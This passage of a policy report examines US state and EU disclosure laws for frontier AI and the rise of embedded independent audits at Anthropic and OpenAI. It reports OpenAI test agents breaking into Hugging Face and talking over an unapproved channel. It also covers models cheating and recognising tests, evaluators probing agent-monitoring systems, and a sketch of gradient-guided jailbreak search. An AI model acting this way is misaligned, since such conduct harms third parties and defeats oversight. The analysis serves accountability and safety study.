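Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the first threshold. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

### Leaks, paperwork and ageing thresholds

McKernon and colleagues discuss several objections to their own plan, including the risk of leaks. A register of training methods would interest competitors and spies, and a leak could help someone build a dangerous model without the necessary precautions. They therefore propose that the government collect only the information it needs for a stated purpose.

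Paperwork could also slow developers down, because they make many versions of each model. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty. Under the plan, one entry could cover a whole family. A developer would submit a full new entry only when a version exceeded the best earlier one by about 20% in size, data, computing or a dangerous ability, or after a set number of years. The developer would also have to confirm or correct its entries twice a year.

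Registering a model only at release leaves a gap, since before then it can escape its developer's control during testing or be stolen. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that registration during development would need much more government staff and cooperation from companies.

The thresholds are harder to fix. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained in 2030 could be far more capable than one trained with the same number of operations in 2027. A threshold that stayed the same would miss a growing number of dangerous models, while cheaper computing would push more ordinary models over it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. California's own law recommends that future safety legislation not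 rely on computing power alone, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The US government also briefly required developers to report. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered them to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with its security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. When McKernon and colleagues published their plan in September 2024, they knew of no model that had reached the higher threshold. That month the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became a binding rule.

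### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bills that followed focused on transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, and left out its most disputed parts, such as liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had already dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts. They also cut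 the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the bill they had passed in June 2025.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and must follow it | Same |
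| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | Same |
| Registration | None | Large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

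A safety framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that danger, and protects the model from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of the model before release. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control.

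The laws let each developer write its own limits on acceptable risk. A developer can loosen these limits, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The state can still fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, but in both laws the section on fines covers only large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model over the threshold could therefore hide an incident without being fined under that section.

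### Fifteen days or 72 hours

When a developer learns that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been hurt, New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's deadline starts to run once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. A report written in three days may contain mistakes, which the law lets the developer correct later.

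Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public won't see these summaries or the incident reports. New York exempts both from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028, so nobody outside government can check a report against what happened.

Developers may also remove passages from the documents they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The text of the New York law doesn't require them to show the full version to the state's regulator, although the attorney general could seek it as evidence in a lawsuit.

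The state attorneys general enforce the fines in court. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue at which a developer counts as large, or less than one day's revenue. In the simple model of deterrence, even certain detection would not deter a violation worth more than $1 million to the company. Releasing a model a few days early could easily be worth that much. Fines for several violations would add up, but fines alone give the largest developers little reason to delay a profitable release.

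### New York's register of developers

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The text of the law, published by the New York State Senate, requires the statement to contain:

- every name the company does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its main owners;
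- three people whom officials can contact.

A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%, and many have no such owner. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

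The regulator is Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

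Registered developers will pay the office's running costs. Gujarat's factories also paid their auditors, but they could choose lenient ones. Paying gives AI developers much less influence, because they can't choose their regulator or withhold the fee.

After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any fees it owes. A year without filing would cost $365,000, which is trivial for such a company. The attorney general might also argue that the statement counts as a document the law requires developers to send, so failing to file it could bring the $1 million fine.

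DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Few companies train models on this scale and earn more than $500 million, so journalists could quickly notice if a well-known one was missing. They would have more trouble finding out why, because the company doesn't have to file an explanation. It might say that none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. Employers in New York City likewise don't have to explain why they have published no audit.

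The required statement also describes the company rather than its models, so it contains none of the information about size, training or test results that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register. DIGIT could require some of this information itself, because the law lets it decide what else the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements. DWT points out that California's agency has no such broad power to write rules.

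### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so a company may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk when nobody has notified it about the model, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

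The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Fines for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as they can for high-risk systems. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

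The power to test a model matters more than the register because it gives officials evidence about the model's abilities that doesn't come from the developer. Officials still depend largely on the company's records to establish how many computing operations it used, and they would find it hard to catch a company that didn't report an unreleased model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

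OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The Midas Project raised its complaint by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report on the model. Both were public, so it needed no inspector or leaked document. Before SB 53, a mismatch between them would have embarrassed OpenAI but would not have broken a state law written for this purpose.

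Outsiders could not settle the dispute, however, because OpenAI had chosen the tests of whether the model could work alone, judged the results, and written the sentence whose meaning was in question. Other developers could learn from the case that a vague framework is safer to publish than a precise one, since critics can catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise is clear. A regulator could reduce the temptation to be vague by requiring each framework to state which test result triggers which safeguard.

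### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

Yet SB 53 reportedly did not cover the break-in. A developer has to report an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

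1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

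Nobody was reported injured in the attack, which rules out the first and third descriptions, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth comes closest, because METR found that agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved, while OpenAI believed they were isolated. But the law refers to deception of the developer, and the main victim was another company. Lawyers could also argue about whether a test of hacking skills was "designed to elicit this behavior". New York's law uses the same four descriptions, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

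Lawmakers set a high bar to spare companies from reporting every software fault, so a developer that loses control of hundreds of agents doesn't have to report it if nobody is hurt. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because pilots and engineers can learn from both. DIGIT could consider a similar requirement under its power to ask for more information, while California would probably need a new law.

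On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. This accusation concerns how OpenAI built and contained its agents, so the state could try to prove it without showing that the company missed a reporting deadline. The suit shows that states can also use laws other than disclosure laws against a developer. New York's law also leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place.

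OpenAI did not control all the evidence of the attack, because some of it was on Hugging Face's systems. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's computers, the state might have had to rely on the company, a whistleblower or an outside evaluator to learn of the damage. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The RAISE Act has no such section, but New York's attorney general runs a portal for whistleblowers from technology companies.

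### Whether disclosure is the right first step

Supporters of these laws argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than such rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

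Regulators also have a reason to collect that evidence soon. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about a federal bill, argues that today's models cheat openly and don't seem to care about being caught. Developers can train a model only against misbehaviour they detect, which tends to leave the kinds that are better hidden. Problems may therefore be easier for regulators to see now than in a few years. This argument for requiring reports early is plausible, but it also implies that developers' own reports will become less reliable.

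Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already claimed to do. Making these practices mandatory can still help, because a company that spends money on safety tests no longer competes with one that publishes nothing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment, but says its value depends on how the state carries it out.

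Critics doubt that the state can find out whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. By contrast, the Carnegie report describes SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. These bodies can receive confidential reports and go to court, but these powers fall far short of the routine access that nuclear inspectors have. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

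Newsom was also cautious about his own law, saying it "does a little, not enough". On 18 November 2026 he proposed safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a power to shut AI down in an emergency and a limit on AI that improves itself, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Legislators introduced several related bills when the state's new session opened in December. Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring audits.

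The case for starting with disclosure was stronger in 2025, when there was less evidence, than after the Hugging Face attack. But the published frameworks are still useful, because an auditor or a court needs a specific promise to compare with what a company did. The two disputes in 2026 point to weaknesses that a state could fix without discarding the rest of the law. It could require reports of near misses and give officials a right to see the tests behind a developer's claims.

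### Who should make the rules

Trump wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. DWT thinks California's and New York's laws could be "prime targets". A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation.

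That objection is partly valid for AI laws in general but weaker for these two, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both deadlines. Both laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if the state approves one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus among state and international regulators that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

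*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare what a developer told one state with what it told another, much as the IAEA compares one country's exports with another's imports.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* asks Congress to adopt what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would gain from having only one set of rules to follow. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* disagrees partly about timing, arguing that states should keep their full powers until Congress has put a strong federal system into effect. If Congress blocks state laws first, developers have less reason to accept equally strict federal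 rules.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws on AI model development. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls its framework the best federal proposal yet, but concludes that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the ban on state laws.

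An early version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a related weakness. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this version did not make its ban on state laws depend on the new federal duties. If a court had struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban could have survived, leaving developers with neither state nor federal rules to follow.

By December 2026 the leading federal proposals no longer blocked stricter state laws. The news site Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

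- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm other people, and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

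Evaluators who work inside a company could examine claims that the public can't check, such as OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once, most of them would not apply until the middle of 2028.

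## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

An auditor with access to an AI company's models, records and staff can check claims that the public has to take on trust. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators at Anthropic found problems that nobody could have noticed from the published reports alone, but the company removed most of the best evidence from one of the evaluators' own reports. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, although the field has no settled standards for judging an audit's quality.

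### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can begin with published documents, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's safety framework with the company's report on GPT-5.3-Codex. This is cheap and needs nobody's permission, but the auditor has to rely entirely on evidence the company wrote.

Testing the model produces new evidence. The auditor sends it questions or tasks and judges the answers, which works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If n independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is about

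3 ÷ n.

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure might still fail once in every 1,000 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore fail 1,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people who want to misuse a model search for unusual requests that work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors miss if they see only a model's outputs. Many AI services combine a model with filters that block dangerous questions or answers. An auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it, so the model may be much less safe than the service appears. The auditor also can't tell whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison lacks the knowledge or has only learned not to share it. The difference matters if someone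 steals the model, because a thief could remove the filters and retrain it to answer.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need "white-box" access, which lets them study the model's parameters and internal calculations and retrain a copy. If the copy explains how to make a poison after a little retraining, the original model already contained that knowledge.

White-box access also makes it much faster to search for weaknesses. Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace one token. An auditor who sees only outputs would have to try them one by one. With the parameters, the auditor can use a single gradient calculation to estimate how each replacement would change the model's answer, then try the few hundred that look most promising.

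Auditors cannot answer some questions by examining the model alone. A high test score means little if the test questions were in the training data, and auditors need that data to check. The company's records show which tests it ran but did not publish, and who decided that a model was safe to release. Staff can explain the records and point out what is missing from them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

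Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or use software that lets them analyse a model remotely without downloading it. The worry is reasonable, because auditors are targets too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key belonging to METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had used the key to run publicly available models. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

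### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier AI company as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to information that isn't public. Testing a chatbot through its public website may be useful, but it isn't an audit under this definition.

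They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Evidence behind the conclusions | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about one AI system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
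| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A company might claim that it never lets its most powerful model run without monitoring. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and test the monitoring on one system. At the next level, an auditor could look through the activity records, interview the engineers and ask about models the company uses only internally. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need evidence that the records were complete and that no unmonitored copy was running elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors still have the same difficulty with undeclared material after decades of work.

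Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a company may alter a model within days of an audit. Serious incidents and new releases would prompt extra reviews, and software would monitor the systems that change fastest.

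Several of the plan's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would get more work if companies and governments adopted the plan. But they would also come under a new supervisor that could withdraw their accreditation, which an industry would not obviously request.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois, voluntary ones in California

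Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. These audits will happen whether or not anyone has complained, whereas officials in California and New York normally have to suspect a violation before they investigate.

Legislators in California and New York had considered requiring audits earlier. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers hire an auditor every year to assess whether they had complied with the law and describe any violations. Developers would have published a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

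A yearly audit is a modest requirement by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a company may have replaced a model by the time an auditor reports on it. Yearly audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release and whether the company keeps proper records. Auditors also need clear commitments to check. During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its own framework was ambiguous. If a framework is that ambiguous, an auditor with full access could establish what the company did and still be unable to decide whether it had broken its promise.

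California has taken a voluntary approach with SB 813, which in its final form lets developers choose to be checked by independent verification organisations. Companies need an incentive to volunteer, and an early version of the bill offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Brundage and colleagues suggest other incentives, such as making audits a condition of government contracts and having insurers state clearly whether they cover harm from AI.

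AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. Under a 2025 version, auditors would have enrolled with a state agency, and members of the public could have reported their misconduct. A register would help customers find out who audited a product and whether anyone had complained about the auditor. But registration would not verify that auditors do good work unless the state also tested their competence or examined their audits.

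### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety claims for about a year before the company gave it employee-like access. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

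METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

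In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. Such evidence is hard to dispute because the company can repeat each attack and see whether it works.

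In its largest investigation at Anthropic so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The investigation ran for 11 weeks from 12 August 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

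METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

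Readers can't judge for themselves which of these figures is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A second opinion would be useful here, because METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way.

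### Not yet a factor of two

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

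METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was incomplete because it left out the company's doubts, but it was not clearly false, since the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have reached that view from the public report alone.

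On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks.

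Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the investigation into research speed, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Whether readers will see more evidence this time depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

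### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

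| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs |
| Company's power over the report | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |

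Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish what they find. This is a serious gap, because the public can't test an unreleased model and has no other way to learn about it. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

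Conversations with employees are restricted too. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial discussion, so the employee can't discuss a problem with them in detail without the company's knowledge. Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

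OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz welcomes the investigations and considers the assessors credible, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

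The pilots had barely started by early December, and Transluce's staff were only due to begin that month. The resulting reports will be better evidence of how well the pilots work than the terms are. Even a narrow investigation could still reveal a lot if it covers an area where something is wrong.

### Who pays, and who knows whom

Factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors, who reported false readings. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. AI evaluators have tried to avoid this conflict of interest by refusing fees. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic for its investigation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update.

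An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR discloses that AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Evaluators also need access to do their work, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew it. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which may count in its favour.

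In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that comparing METR to bank inspectors is misleading, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

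The point about authority is right. A bank can't send its inspectors home, and the inspectors' employer can punish the bank. The claim that METR's ties make its work worthless is harder to defend, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, arithmetic and wording. But it agreed both times that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous just as Anthropic was about to release it.

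A law could deal with both problems by funding audits from a levy on all developers and having someone other than the developer choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. They also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor.

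### Evidence that others can judge

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She says AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the available tests. She wants outside investigators to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

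Published evidence would also help people judge the evaluators. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they could disagree with its interpretation. Companies would find it harder to hide behind a friendly evaluator, because a weak investigation would be visible. Rival companies could also use the evidence to copy safety methods that work.

Anthropic's redactions show how difficult this is. Details of how a company trains its models may be essential to an argument about risk but also valuable to competitors, and Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors. Publishing everything might speed up the race that many safety researchers want to slow down. But a company can use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

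Evaluators have responded by negotiating the right to say when redactions matter. METR lists the types of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Sending the full report to someone outside the company would go further. The committee that will receive Transluce's complete findings oversees OpenAI on behalf of its parent foundation, so it is independent of management but not of the organisation. A government regulator would be a better recipient, if it had staff who could understand the report and keep it secret. (In some cases cryptographic proofs could confirm a test result without revealing the model, but not the reasoning behind a judgement about risk.)

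### Too few auditors

The same few organisations carry out many of these audits. METR has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and run a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This gives METR a rare ability to compare companies, but its blind spots could affect what the public knows about all of them, and losing a few senior people could set back several investigations at once.

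Demand for audits is likely to grow quickly. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Illinois law will soon require audits. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, both of which have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Large consulting firms can supply people faster than small non-profits, but they may know less about how AI tests go wrong, and some sell other services to the companies they would audit.

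Even experts have trouble testing models, because models show signs of recognising when they are being tested and can behave differently as a result, as Apollo Research found in joint work with OpenAI. Volkswagen's software similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. An auditor can partly get around this problem by examining records of how a company's staff have used a model in ordinary work, which is one reason internal access is valuable.

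Without agreed standards, a company can satisfy a legal duty to be audited by hiring the least demanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors be accredited and that governments create a body to supervise them. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock markets.

### What inspectors find when they check the auditors

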